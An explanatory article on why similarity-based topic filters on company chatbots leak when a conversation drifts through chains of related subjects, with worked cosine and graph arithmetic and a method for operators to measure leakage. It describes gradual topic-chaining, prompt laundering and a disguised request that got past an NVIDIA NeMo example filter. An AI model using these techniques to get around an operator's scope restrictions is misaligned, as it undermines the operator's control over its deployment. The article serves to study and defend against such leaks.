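# Why similarity-based topic restrictions on chatbots leak through chains of related subjects

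## What a topic restriction is and what counts as a leak

A topic restriction is a rule that makes a chatbot answer questions on some subjects and decline the rest. Shops, banks and airlines apply such rules to their website assistants, many of which run on large language models that could otherwise respond on almost any subject. For instance, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings tells customers they may use its assistant, Buddy, for a "Permitted Purpose" such as finding products, reading do-it-yourself information or checking stock.

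An operator can write the restriction into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user types anything, and rely on the model to follow them. The operator can instead put a separate filter in front of the model to check each message. One common kind, a similarity-based filter, admits a message if its meaning is close enough to something the operator has already allowed. But a conversation can move through a chain of subjects, each close to the one before, and end up far from where it began. The restriction leaks when a chain leads the chatbot to answer on a subject outside its intended scope.

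### Why operators restrict subjects

In December 2025 the news outlet The Information reported that a chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website had answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the startup whose software ran the chatbot, apologized to Gap. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra blamed a "bad actor" who had been attacking more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. Sierra said it had intercepted every attempt except the one on Gap, where the guardrails (the filters around the model) were misconfigured. Other companies' chatbots went off topic without being attacked. The chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, told a reporter for The Information how much vodka to buy for a holiday party of about 20 people, and replied to medical and legal questions about a guest getting hurt. The chatbot of AutoRabit,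 which sells tools to software developers, suggested that first-time users of magic mushrooms take a smaller dose.

These cases can embarrass a company, which may also be legally responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, to apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered it to pay $812.02. A topic restriction would not have helped, since an airline's chatbot is meant to discuss bereavement fares. But if a company is responsible for everything its chatbot tells customers,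 each additional subject the chatbot discusses is another on which a wrong answer could leave the company liable. Inside Retail (2026) makes a similar point about Australian shops, which can breach consumer law if their chatbots misstate a shopper's right to a refund.

Some advice is reserved for qualified people. Internet Retailing reported that Bunnings's chatbot gave a customer in Queensland six steps for replacing the plug on an extension cord, although state law forbids unlicensed people to do that work. This case is difficult for any filter because the forbidden subject is so close to the permitted ones. Replacing a plug is a typical do-it-yourself question, and Bunnings includes do-it-yourself information in its list of permitted uses.

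Legislators have also started to bar chatbots from whole subjects. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

Another reason for a restriction is the cost of computing, which the operator usually pays and which grows with every answer. The best-known example is disputed. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes how developers got Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, to write computer code, and how one of them then connected it to a programming tool. Chipotle called the viral image doctored and denied that Pepper can write code at all. A law professor whom Gizmodo interviewed also thought that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. For a single stray question, cost is probably the weakest reason for a restriction.

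*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) treats keeping to a purpose as a kind of safety in its own right. It defines this "operational safety" as the ability to refuse queries outside the chatbot's purpose while staying helpful on queries inside it. The paper argues that a chatbot that answers even a harmless forbidden question "has fundamentally lost control". That seems too strong for a cooking assistant that says a few words about ancient history, but an operator has little reason to trust a filter on harmful subjects if it fails on harmless ones.

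### How a filter scores a message

A similarity filter uses embeddings to measure how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A model trained on large amounts of text produces the list, which typically contains hundreds of numbers, though two are enough to show the arithmetic.

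Suppose that an embedding model places recipes at (1.00, 0.00), salt at (0.94, 0.34) and civil engineering at (0.17, 0.98). (These values are invented.) Draw an arrow from the origin to each point. The cosine similarity of two subjects is the cosine of the angle between their arrows: 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they stand at a right angle. To calculate it, multiply the first coordinates together, multiply the second coordinates together, add the two products, and divide by the lengths of the arrows:

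$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

All three arrows have length 1, apart from rounding, so the division changes nothing. Recipes and salt score 1.00 × 0.94 + 0.00 × 0.34 = 0.94. Recipes and civil engineering score 1.00 × 0.17 + 0.00 × 0.98 = 0.17.

The filter then needs a threshold, the lowest score at which it accepts a message. With a threshold of 0.90, a recipe assistant that compares every message with the point for recipes will accept a question about salt and decline one about civil engineering, which is presumably what its operator wants. The point of comparison, here recipes, is called the anchor, and it doesn't have to be a single word. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, tested one filter that compared the user's message with the whole system prompt, and another that compared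 it with six stored examples, three on-topic and three off-topic.

A classifier replaces this geometric score with a learned one. Chua and colleagues had a language model write a large number of system prompts, each with user messages that did or did not fit it, and trained classifiers on the pairs. Given a new pair, the classifier estimates the probability that the message is off-topic. The operator still has to choose a threshold for this probability.

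Both kinds of filter can admit a message that is out of scope (false acceptance) or decline one that is in scope (false refusal). Much of the technical literature treats "off-topic" as the positive verdict, so a "false positive" there is a false refusal. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. The cosine filter that Chua and colleagues tested rarely refused a legitimate message but let through more than half of the off-topic ones.

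False refusals annoy the people the chatbot is meant to serve. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) describes a customer who asked the bank's chatbot about merging two Virgin Money savings accounts and got a warning about bad language. The fault apparently lay in a check on wording, not on topic, and the bank insisted that more than a single banned word was involved. An operator who sets a similarity threshold too high can expect the same sort of complaint.

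### Why similarity does not carry over

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Having the same weight is transitive, because if one coin weighs the same as a second, and the second weighs the same as a third, then the first weighs the same as the third. Similarity is not transitive, because A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C.

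A row of 41 colour patches running from red to yellow illustrates the difference. Each patch is 2 units of shade further along than the last, and the viewer can notice a difference only when it reaches 3 units. Any two neighbours therefore look alike, but the first and third patches differ by 4 units, so the viewer can tell them apart. The two ends of the row are 80 units apart, and one is plainly red and the other plainly yellow. The fact that each patch looks like the next doesn't mean that all the patches look alike.

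A similarity threshold can miss a change of subject that happens in small steps. Suppose someone asks a recipe assistant for a bread recipe, then why dough needs salt, and then how people got salt before modern transport, which brings up the salt trade. Traders needed roads, so the user asks about Roman roads, and then about how engineers today design a road bed that drains and bears heavy loads. Each question follows naturally from the one before, but the last is about civil engineering.

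With the two missing subjects added to the invented map, each 20 degrees further round than the last, the scores come out as follows.

| Subject | Position | Similarity to recipes | Similarity to the subject before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | – |
| Salt | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Salt trade | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Roman roads | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
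| Civil engineering | (0.17, 0.98) | 0.17 | 0.94 |

Each message scores 0.94 for similarity to the previous turn, above the threshold of 0.90, but similarity to recipes falls from 0.94 to 0.17 over the conversation. A rolling rule, which compares each message with the previous turn, therefore lets the whole conversation through. A fixed-anchor rule, which compares every message with recipes, stops it at the salt trade.

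A graph can describe such chains. It is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some pairs of them. In a similarity graph, the nodes are subjects, and a link joins two subjects whose similarity reaches the threshold. A hop is a move along one link, and a path is a sequence of hops, so a chain of subjects is a path in the similarity graph. A connected component is a set of nodes that are all joined to one another by paths, with no link leading out of the set. At a threshold of 0.90, the five subjects above form one connected component, with four hops between recipes and civil engineering. At 0.95, no links remain, so each subject is its own component. The higher threshold would stop the chain, but it would also make the recipe assistant refuse to talk about salt.

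Real subjects will not be so evenly spaced, and a chain can drift in many more directions in a space of several hundred dimensions. The table proves only that such a chain is possible. Measurements are needed to show whether the subjects people actually raise form chains like this.

### Telling a leak from other failures

A leak occurs when a chatbot accepts a subject outside its intended scope because a chain of related subjects led to it. A tester can check for this by asking the same chatbot the last question in a fresh conversation, with the subject spelled out in full so that the question does not depend on earlier turns. If the chatbot declines the question there but answered it at the end of the chain, the chain made the difference. If it answers in the fresh conversation too, the filter has made an ordinary classification error on a single message, not a leak. Glean's vodka advice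 looks like an ordinary error, since the reporter seems to have asked for it directly.

Disguised requests are a separate problem. Lei and colleagues made them by a method they call prompt laundering, in which a language model rewrites a forbidden question so that it seems to belong to the chatbot's field but keeps the content that determines the answer. The models in their study failed on laundered questions far more often than on plain ones. With the recipe assistant, one might ask for the load calculations of a road bridge and describe the bridge as gingerbread. This takes only one message and works by concealing the subject. In a chain, the question about Roman roads doesn't hide its subject, and a person reading the transcript could easily spot where the subject changed.

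A leak doesn't require bad intent. Chua and colleagues distinguish off-topic messages from jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get harmful or forbidden content out of a model, and they note that users sometimes stray outside a chatbot's scope without knowing it. Someone who asks about bread and then about salt may just be curious. Someone else could send the same messages in the same order because they know the direct question fails, and the filter would treat both users identically. Blocking users who seem malicious would therefore not prevent leaks to curious ones.

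None of the incidents above is a documented leak in this sense. Sierra attributed the Gap case to an attacker and a misconfigured guardrail, and the Bunnings chatbot gave its plug instructions in reply to a direct question. These incidents are good evidence that operators have reasons to care about scope, but they don't show how often chains defeat a restriction.

The recipe example is harmless by design, but nothing in the mechanism depends on that. Similar steps might lead from recipes to comfort food, to eating under stress, to low mood, and from there to something resembling the therapy that seven US states forbid chatbots to provide. (Whether a stray exchange of this sort would break any of those laws depends on their wording.)

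The step at which the leak begins is harder to identify. Embeddings cannot determine it, because the operator decides the intended scope, which may be irregular, as the extension cord example showed. Chua and colleagues define an off-topic message as one "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt". That definition is workable for civil engineering but not much help with the salt trade. Lei and colleagues avoided borderline cases in their set of legitimate questions by keeping only those that all three human annotators placed in scope. An operator can do something similar by listing, before any testing, subjects that are clearly in or out of scope. Without such a list, two people can read the same transcript and agree that the assistant should not have discussed road beds, but still disagree about whether it went wrong one or two questions earlier.

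## Working out what a similarity rule lets in

Whether a restriction can leak through a chain depends mainly on what the filter compares each message with. Earlier messages can change the result for later ones only if that reference changes during the conversation. An operator can usually check this in the product's documentation or configuration file before running any tests.

### Five things to compare a message with

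The simplest reference is a fixed description of the scope. One of the filters that Chua and colleagues tested used embeddings to score each message against the system prompt. Software vendors often give the description to a language model instead. In the check that OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents, the operator writes a sentence or two about the business, such as customer support for an online shop, and a language model judges whether a message falls outside it. The check's "confidence threshold", 0.7 in OpenAI's example, is how confident the model has to be that a message is off-topic before the check blocks it. This threshold is not a cosine, so the geometry below does not apply to it.

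The website software Drupal has a similar check, also with a misleading number. According to Drupal's *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, the operator lists allowed and forbidden topics, and a language model names the ones it finds in the user's message. The optional "similarity threshold", 0.75 by default, applies only to the spelling of topic names. It is meant for cases where the model returns "banana fruit" and the list has "banana". Drupal's sample list of allowed topics for a support chatbot includes "general inquiries", which a language model could take to cover almost anything.

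An operator can also supply fixed examples of acceptable messages. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a guide to software that sits between a company's applications and its language models, gives a sample allow list for a shop. The list has three questions, about a refund, a missing package and a change of address. A message passes if it scores at least 0.3 against any one of them, so only the nearest example matters. API7 scores each of the user's messages separately because a short off-topic message would barely affect the score of a long, ordinary conversation. But one message that resembles none of the examples blocks the whole request, and API7 warns that a bare "ok, thanks" can do this. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* shows the same design with four phrases about programming and a threshold of 0.60.

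NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for chatbot filters, also uses examples. *Topical Rails* describes a bot for questions about company policy that refused to explain how to cook an apple pie, but began to cooperate when the user claimed that the company policy contained two apple pie recipes. The user disguised the request within a single message rather than using a chain of related subjects. After the developer listed "How can I cook pasta?" and a similar question as examples of a forbidden topic, the bot refused the same message. A language model normally decides which examples a message matches. In an optional mode described in *Guardrails Configuration*, the toolkit relies on embeddings alone when the similarity exceeds a threshold (0.75 in the sample configuration) and calls the language model only below that.

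A filter with several examples has to combine their scores. Redis' *Semantic Router*, which sorts messages into categories by their distance from reference phrases, can use the average (the default), the minimum or the sum of those distances.

A rolling rule compares each new message with the previous turn or turns. This is attractive because a follow-up such as "And how long in the oven?" resembles the question before it more than any description of the scope. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Drupal and API7 don't describe a purely rolling rule in their guides to topic checks, so it may be more common in filters that developers write for themselves.

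A self-extending rule adds each admitted message to its store of examples, perhaps so that the filter covers new phrasings. Redis provides a command for adding phrases to an existing category, and Aurelio's *Routers*, the guide to a similar tool, shows how to add a category while the system is running. Both companies present this as a manual step, but a developer could easily write a program that runs the command after every accepted message.

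Finally, a language model can read the conversation as a whole. NVIDIA offers a model that takes the operator's topic rules and the conversation so far, and labels the user's last message "on-topic" or "off-topic". NVIDIA's *Topic Control* explains that the rules stay fixed in the system prompt. A change to the code of OpenAI's off-topic check, *Adding multi-turn support to all LLM based guardrails*, gave it up to the last ten turns by default, and a developer can set the number to one to check only the current message. Drupal's check receives the full history but checks only the last message, according to a report on the project's website, *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*. The report treats this as a fault, but it has an advantage against chains of related subjects because earlier messages cannot influence the verdict.

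It is hard to tell from documentation whether a model that reads the conversation behaves more like a fixed-anchor rule or a rolling one. The written scope stays the same, but earlier turns may make the latest question look relevant. A question about Roman roads seems odd in a conversation about recipes, but less so right after a question about the salt trade. The recipe question that opened the conversation also eventually falls outside a ten-turn window. NVIDIA trained its model on 1,080 synthetic conversations with about four off-topic turns inserted into each. That should teach the model to detect sudden changes of subject, but NVIDIA doesn't mention gradual ones.

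### What a moving reference can reach

For a rule based on embeddings, the similarity graph of a list of subjects, drawn at the filter's threshold, shows exactly which of them a chain can reach. Suppose a conversation opens on subject *s*, which the filter has to judge in another way because nothing precedes it. A rolling rule then compares each message with the last one it admitted. Over all possible conversations that open on *s*, this rule can admit every subject in the connected component that contains *s*, and no others. Both parts of this claim can be proved by induction.

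The filter admits only subjects in the same component as the opening subject *s*. Suppose the *n*th admitted subject is in that component. The filter admits the next message only if its similarity to the *n*th subject reaches the threshold, which means that a link joins the two. The next subject is therefore in the component too, and by induction so is every later one.

The filter can admit every subject in the component. For any subject *t* in the component, there is by definition a path of links from *s* to *t*. The user asks about the subjects on this path in order. If the filter has admitted one subject, it will also admit the next, because a link joins them, and so the user eventually reaches *t*.

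The result shows which subjects users could reach but does not predict which ones they will ask about. The graph's nodes are really messages rather than subjects. A user who finds no link between the salt trade and Roman roads can write a question that mentions both, and its embedding will probably lie between those of the two subjects. A graph an operator draws from a list of single subjects may therefore miss some links.

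The proof also assumes that a refused message does not become the new reference. If it does, the rule restricts almost nothing, because a user can ask about civil engineering, get a refusal and send the same question again. The second message is identical to the first, so it scores 1 and the filter admits it. OpenAI's *Quickstart* advises developers to add a message to the conversation history only after it has passed the checks. This advice is general, but a rolling rule would depend on it.

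Comparing each message with more earlier turns doesn't solve the problem. If the filter takes the highest score against any of the last five admitted messages, the same proof applies. If it averages the five embeddings, a user can ask about the newest subject five times in different words, which brings the average close to that subject, and then move on. Averaging can even let in subjects that the original rule would block, because a third subject may be close enough to the average of two others without being close enough to either.

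By the same induction, a self-extending rule that scores a message against the nearest example in its store can eventually admit every component that contains one of the operator's original examples. The damage lasts longer than with a rolling rule, which starts again with each conversation, because the store keeps every example it adds. If all users share the store, one customer's chain from bread to road beds lets the next customer ask about road beds directly. A tester who asked the chain's last question in a fresh conversation would then see it accepted and blame an ordinary classification error. To detect the leak, the tester would first have to reset the store to the original examples.

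A filter that adds accepted messages to its store drifts more slowly if it compares new messages with the store's average rather than with the nearest example, because each addition shifts the average less than the one before. Suppose the store starts with ten examples pointing in the same direction and the similarity threshold is 0.8. A user who always asks the most distant question the filter will accept needs a little over thirty messages to reach a subject at right angles to the starting point. With a thousand initial examples, the same user would need about three thousand. If the filter used the nearest example, three messages could be enough in either case.

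Single-linkage clustering, a statistical method for sorting items into groups, can find these connected components. It starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair of items, one from each group. If it stops when no pair of items in different groups reaches the threshold, the groups are the components of the similarity graph, because no links run between groups and a chain of links connects any two items within a group. An operator can therefore use standard clustering software to work out what a rolling rule could admit.

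The method tends to produce long, thin groups whose opposite ends have little in common, which statisticians call chaining. Astronomers find this useful because galaxies often do lie in long strings. In a topic restriction, chaining is the fault, because it connects unrelated subjects such as recipes and civil engineering on the invented map. Whether real subjects also merge into one large group has to be measured.

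### What a fixed anchor admits

A fixed-anchor rule does not depend on the graph in this way. If its cosine similarity threshold is 0.8, it admits every message whose embedding is within arccos 0.8, or about 36.9 degrees, of the anchor. Since only the direction of an embedding matters here, we can picture all messages as points on a sphere. The admitted messages form a cap around the anchor, like the part of the Earth north of a line of latitude.

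Nothing in this condition refers to the conversation, so no conversation can enlarge the cap. If the filter refuses a question about road beds as an opening message, it will refuse the same question after fifty messages about salt. (This holds for the text that the filter sees. A follow-up that leaves its subject unstated may get a quite different score.)

Two messages in the same cap can be much less similar to each other than the threshold suggests. If they lie on opposite sides of the anchor, each 36.9 degrees from it, they are 73.7 degrees apart and their similarity is only 0.28. A recipe assistant might accept one question about the chemistry of baking soda and another about the price of restaurant ovens, although the two have little to do with each other. This isn't a leak, because the filter would have accepted either question on its own.

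If the rule compares a message with several examples and uses the highest score, the admitted region is a union of caps, one around each example. More examples let the operator fit an irregular scope, but each one also admits everything close to it, including any forbidden subjects. API7 also accepts a list of forbidden examples, which overrides the allowed ones and so cuts caps out of the region. This makes the boundary more complicated, but nothing said in the conversation can change it.

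The caps can be very large. The sample threshold of 0.3 in API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* allows anything within 72.5 degrees of an example. In its test, legitimate support requests scored between 0.309 and 0.574 against the three sample questions, and off-topic requests scored at most 0.180. A fixed-anchor rule seems to separate the two groups in this small test, though the lowest-scoring legitimate request passed by less than 0.01. A rolling rule with the same threshold would be nearly useless, because two steps could take a conversation 145 degrees from where it started.

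Averaging the scores over all the examples gives a single cap again, and it may be smaller than the operator expects. If three examples are at right angles to one another, an exact copy of one scores 1 against the original and 0 against the other two, for an average of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would reject its own examples.

### How far each step can turn

The recipe conversation turned 20 degrees at each step, but a filter with a threshold of 0.8 would allow nearly twice that. Adding up such steps is easier with angles, because cosine similarity does not behave like a distance. With a true distance, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Programmers often define the distance between two texts as 1 minus their cosine similarity. By that measure, two steps of 0.2 each, 0.4 in total, can end 0.72 from the start.

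Angles do obey the rule for detours, so the angle between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of the angles along it. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, used this fact to find the lowest similarity that two texts *x* and *y* can have when their similarities to a third text *z* are known:

$$\cos(x,y) \ge \cos(x,z)\cos(z,y) - \sqrt{(1-\cos^2(x,z))(1-\cos^2(z,y))}$$

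If both steps score 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Schubert also gives the upper limit, which replaces the minus with a plus and here equals 1, since the second step can lead back to the start. After two steps of 0.8, the similarity between the first and last subjects can therefore be anything from 0.28 to 1.

A third step in the same direction brings the total turn to 110.6 degrees, well past a right angle, and the similarity to −0.35. The minimum number of steps needed to reach a right angle is 90 degrees divided by the largest permitted turn, rounded up. The last column of the table gives the average similarity to the starting point if the same number of steps go in random directions instead.

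| Threshold | Largest turn per step | Fewest steps to a right angle | Average similarity after as many random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 3 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 4 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 5 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 12 | 0.89 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only two steps to the chain, and would presumably make the filter refuse many reasonable follow-up questions. The gain is small because the cosine is almost flat near zero degrees, so a fairly large change in angle lowers similarity only slightly. To halve the permitted angle, the operator has to cut the gap between the threshold and 1 to about a quarter of its current size.

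The step counts describe a user who heads straight for a distant subject. Someone who is only curious has no such target. Suppose that each message scores exactly the threshold against the one before, but that the direction of the turn is random. The sideways part of the step is then as likely to bring the conversation back towards its starting subject as to take it further away, so on average it contributes nothing. What remains is the previous similarity to the start, multiplied by the threshold. With τ for the threshold, the expected similarity after *n* steps is

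$$\tau^n$$

At a threshold of 0.8, this gives 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33 over five steps. The 0.64 after two steps is also the midpoint of Schubert's range from 0.28 to 1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most random steps land close to the average. With 384 dimensions, the similarity after two steps would typically be within about 0.02 of 0.64 if all directions were equally likely.

Real conversations probably fall between the two cases, and many of their steps will be smaller than the maximum the threshold allows. Both calculations also assume that a subject exists at each intermediate point. Actual subjects may leave gaps that no permitted step can cross, or may connect only by a roundabout path. The step counts are therefore lower limits on how many steps a chain needs to reach a right angle, and a chain that short may not exist.

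### Why a threshold does not transfer between models

On the invented map, civil engineering lay almost at a right angle to recipes. Many real embedding models place unrelated texts closer together than that. On 1 September 2026, API7 measured how five models scored ordinary requests against lists of forbidden examples. The highest score for an unrelated request ranged from 0.198 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to 0.542 with Google's gemini-embedding-001. A similarity of 0.542 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, which two steps at a threshold of 0.8 can cover. API7 used only 15 unrelated English requests, so a different set could easily change the exact maxima. But all five models scored the same requests, and the differences between them are large.

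Tacheny (2026) made a larger comparison in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, running six widely used embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people had rated 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8. The share of pairs that reached a cosine of 0.8 varied widely from model to model.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
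|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

NeMo Guardrails uses all-MiniLM as its default model, according to NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers*. If an operator replaced it with gte-base and kept a threshold of 0.8, the filter would go from accepting about a quarter of these sentence pairs to more than four-fifths.

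All six models, including gte-base, put the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. They differ mainly in where their scores fall on the scale. Tacheny explains that training crowds embeddings into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts point in similar directions and have a high cosine. How narrow the cone is depends partly on the training settings. For example, e5-base was trained with a "temperature" of 0.01, a number by which the training procedure divides each cosine before it compares right and wrong matches. Dividing by 0.01 turns a difference of 0.05 into 5, which the exponential function that follows turns into a ratio of almost 150 to 1. The model can therefore meet its training objective while its scores stay very close together.

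Some score ranges are narrower still. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compared survey answers with statements that represent points on a rating scale, and found that the raw cosine similarities typically fell within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide, such as 0.75 to 0.83. Answers to the same survey question are bound to resemble one another, so a chatbot that receives questions on many subjects should produce a wider range. But if most scores fall within a range of 0.10, moving the threshold by 0.02 can change the verdict on a large share of questions.

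*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model's embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions instead of spreading evenly. Across nineteen models, the share of variance in the most dominant dimension predicted how much other similarity measures would improve on cosine. For models that spread their embeddings well, including the fine-tuned ones that most companies use for search, the paper found no reason to replace cosine. But it tested how well each measure performs, and a measure can rank texts correctly even if the same value means something different in each model.

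Vendors give similar warnings. NVIDIA uses a threshold of 0.75 in its sample configuration but notes beside it that "Threshold values are model dependent", and API7 supplies no default. Aurelio's *Threshold optimization* shows how badly a default can perform. With every threshold at the default of 0.5, Aurelio's tool put only 35% of a set of sample questions in the right category. Fitting the thresholds raised this to 89%, though that figure overstates the method's accuracy because Aurelio used the same questions for fitting and testing. The fitted thresholds fell to between 0.05 and 0.32, depending on the category. At 0.05 the cap extends 87 degrees from its centre and covers nearly half the sphere.

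The choice of model determines how far a chain can move in one hop. Sentence pairs that the top three models in the table scored near 0.8 cosine had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76, but pairs that e5-base or gte-base scored near 0.8 averaged only about 0.2. With either of those two models, a rolling rule at 0.8 might accept a direct move between subjects that people consider barely related, so a user could leave the allowed topic with little or no chaining.

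Tacheny's remedy is to translate each model's scores onto the human scale. For each model, he fitted an increasing function to pairs that people had rated, so that higher cosines still give higher scores. For every model, at least 78.9% of new pairs from the same collection with a translated score of 0.8 or more also had a human rating of 0.8 or more. The values did not hold for two other collections, which people had rated under different instructions. An operator would therefore need ratings that reflect the intended scope rather than general judgments about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

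Translating the scores makes a threshold easier to choose but does not break any chains. Because the function preserves the order of the scores, each threshold on the new scale accepts the same pairs as some threshold on the old one. The similarity graph therefore keeps the same links, and a rolling rule can reach the same connected component as before. Angle calculations still require the original cosine, since a translated score of 0.8 no longer corresponds to 36.9 degrees.

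Changing the embedding model, by contrast, can alter the graph itself. In Tacheny's tests, any two of the six models disagreed 8.0% to 14.8% of the time about which of two sentence pairs was more similar. Adjusting the threshold can't remove those disagreements, so an operator who switches models has to recompute the graph.

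## Checking whether subjects join into one connected network

A rolling rule can admit every subject in the connected component where the conversation opens, so an operator needs to know how large that component is and what it contains. If a hardware shop's subjects fall into many small groups at the filter's threshold, a chain that starts with door hinges ends near door hinges, but if almost all of them belong to one component, the chain can reach almost any subject. Percolation theory, the study of how networks join up as they gain links, shows that a network can change from many small groups to one large component within a narrow range of thresholds.

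### How a random network joins up

The simplest case is a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, whatever links the other pairs have. With few links, it consists of single nodes and small clumps. Further links merge the clumps until one of them holds a substantial share of all the nodes. This is the giant component, and the point at which it first appears is the percolation threshold. In a random graph, that point comes when nodes have one link each on average. (The percolation threshold here is a number of links, not a similarity score.)

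A short calculation gives the size of the giant component. Let *n* be the number of nodes, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the share of nodes in the giant component. A node stays outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it. Any other node has a link to it with probability *k*/*n* and belongs to the giant component with probability *S*, so the chance that this other node pulls it in is *kS*/*n*. The chance of escaping all *n* of them is (1 − *kS*/*n*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*kS*) when *n* is large. But the chance of being outside is also 1 − *S*, and so

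$$S = 1 - e^{-kS}$$

The equation always has the solution *S* = 0. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) shows when there is another by plotting both sides. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is a curve that starts at zero with slope *k* and then flattens. If *k* is 1 or less, the curve never rises above the line, and there is no giant component. If *k* is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line and crosses it further along, at a point that gives the size of the giant component.

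| Average links per node | Share of nodes in the giant component |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 51% |
| 2.0 | 80% |
| 3.0 | 94% |

Each link has two ends, so 1,000 subjects with an average of one link each have only 500 links among 499,500 possible pairs. An operator who saw that only one pair in a thousand reached the threshold would probably consider the filter strict. But if three pairs in a thousand are linked, a random graph of this size has 94% of its nodes in one component.

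### Sweeping the threshold

Similarities between real subjects are not random, so the operator has to measure how they connect. Doing so requires only the filter's embedding model and a short program.

1. List subjects that the chatbot should discuss, subjects that it should refuse, and ordinary subjects that might lie between them.
2. Write each subject as a question that a customer might ask, and embed it with the model that the filter uses.
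3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Starting with a high threshold, link the pairs that reach it, find the connected components, and record what share of the subjects the largest one holds.
5. Lower the threshold a little and repeat, then plot the share against the threshold.
6. At the threshold the filter actually uses, list every forbidden subject that shares a component with an allowed one.

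Subjects that connect two others are easy to leave out of the graph. The operator of a recipe assistant has no particular reason to list the salt trade as allowed or forbidden, but without it the graph may show no path from salt to Roman roads, even though a user could get from one to the other.

A steep rise in the plot shows where separate groups merge. A filter whose threshold lies just above the rise has little margin for error, since a new version of the embedding model could shift the scores enough to connect all the subjects. When the list of subjects is short, the rise can be ragged and hard to locate. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) describes a second measure that helps, the average size of the component containing a randomly chosen node, excluding the giant component. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz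 and Watts, 2001) gives this average as 1/(1 − *k* + *kS*) for a random graph. The average is 2 nodes at 0.5 links per node and 10 nodes at 0.9, and it grows without limit as *k* approaches 1. By 1.4 links per node it has fallen to about 3, because the giant component has absorbed the larger clumps. A peak in this measure therefore marks the transition even when the main curve is unclear.

The list in step 6 matters more to an operator than the plot. A component with 5% of the subjects is a problem if it contains both bread and bridge design, while one with 60% may be harmless if everything in it is about food. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) models how people name animals as a search that starts from the word "animal", on a network that links words whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The model also selects a component by the words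 in it, keeping only the one that contains "animal" even if there are animals in others. An operator can likewise take each subject likely to open a conversation and look only at its component.

If most of a model's scores fall within a range of 0.10, a sweep in steps of 0.05 could skip the whole transition. It is safer to sort all the pairs from most to least similar and add them one at a time, noting the score whenever a pair merges two components. A list of 500 subjects has 124,750 pairs, but only 499 of them can cause a merger, because each merger reduces the number of components by one. Those 499 scores describe the whole curve exactly, and they are also the scores at which single-linkage clustering merges its groups.

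### The weakest link on the best chain

The same calculation gives, for any two subjects, the highest threshold at which a chain still joins them. A chain holds only up to the similarity of its weakest link, so the best chain between two subjects is the one whose weakest link has the highest score. That score is the subjects' bottleneck similarity, and it is the point at which they first join the same component as the threshold falls.

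On the earlier map every step from recipes to civil engineering scored 0.94. A real chain will be less even, so suppose instead that recipes and salt score 0.72, salt and the salt trade 0.81, the salt trade and Roman roads 0.66, and Roman roads and civil engineering 0.70. Recipes and civil engineering score 0.15, and all other pairs score below 0.66. (These values are invented too.)

| Threshold | Connected components | Share in the largest |
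|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Five single subjects | 20% |
| 0.75 | Salt and salt trade; three single subjects | 40% |
| 0.71 | Recipes, salt and salt trade; two single subjects | 60% |
| 0.70 | Recipes, salt and salt trade; Roman roads and civil engineering | 60% |
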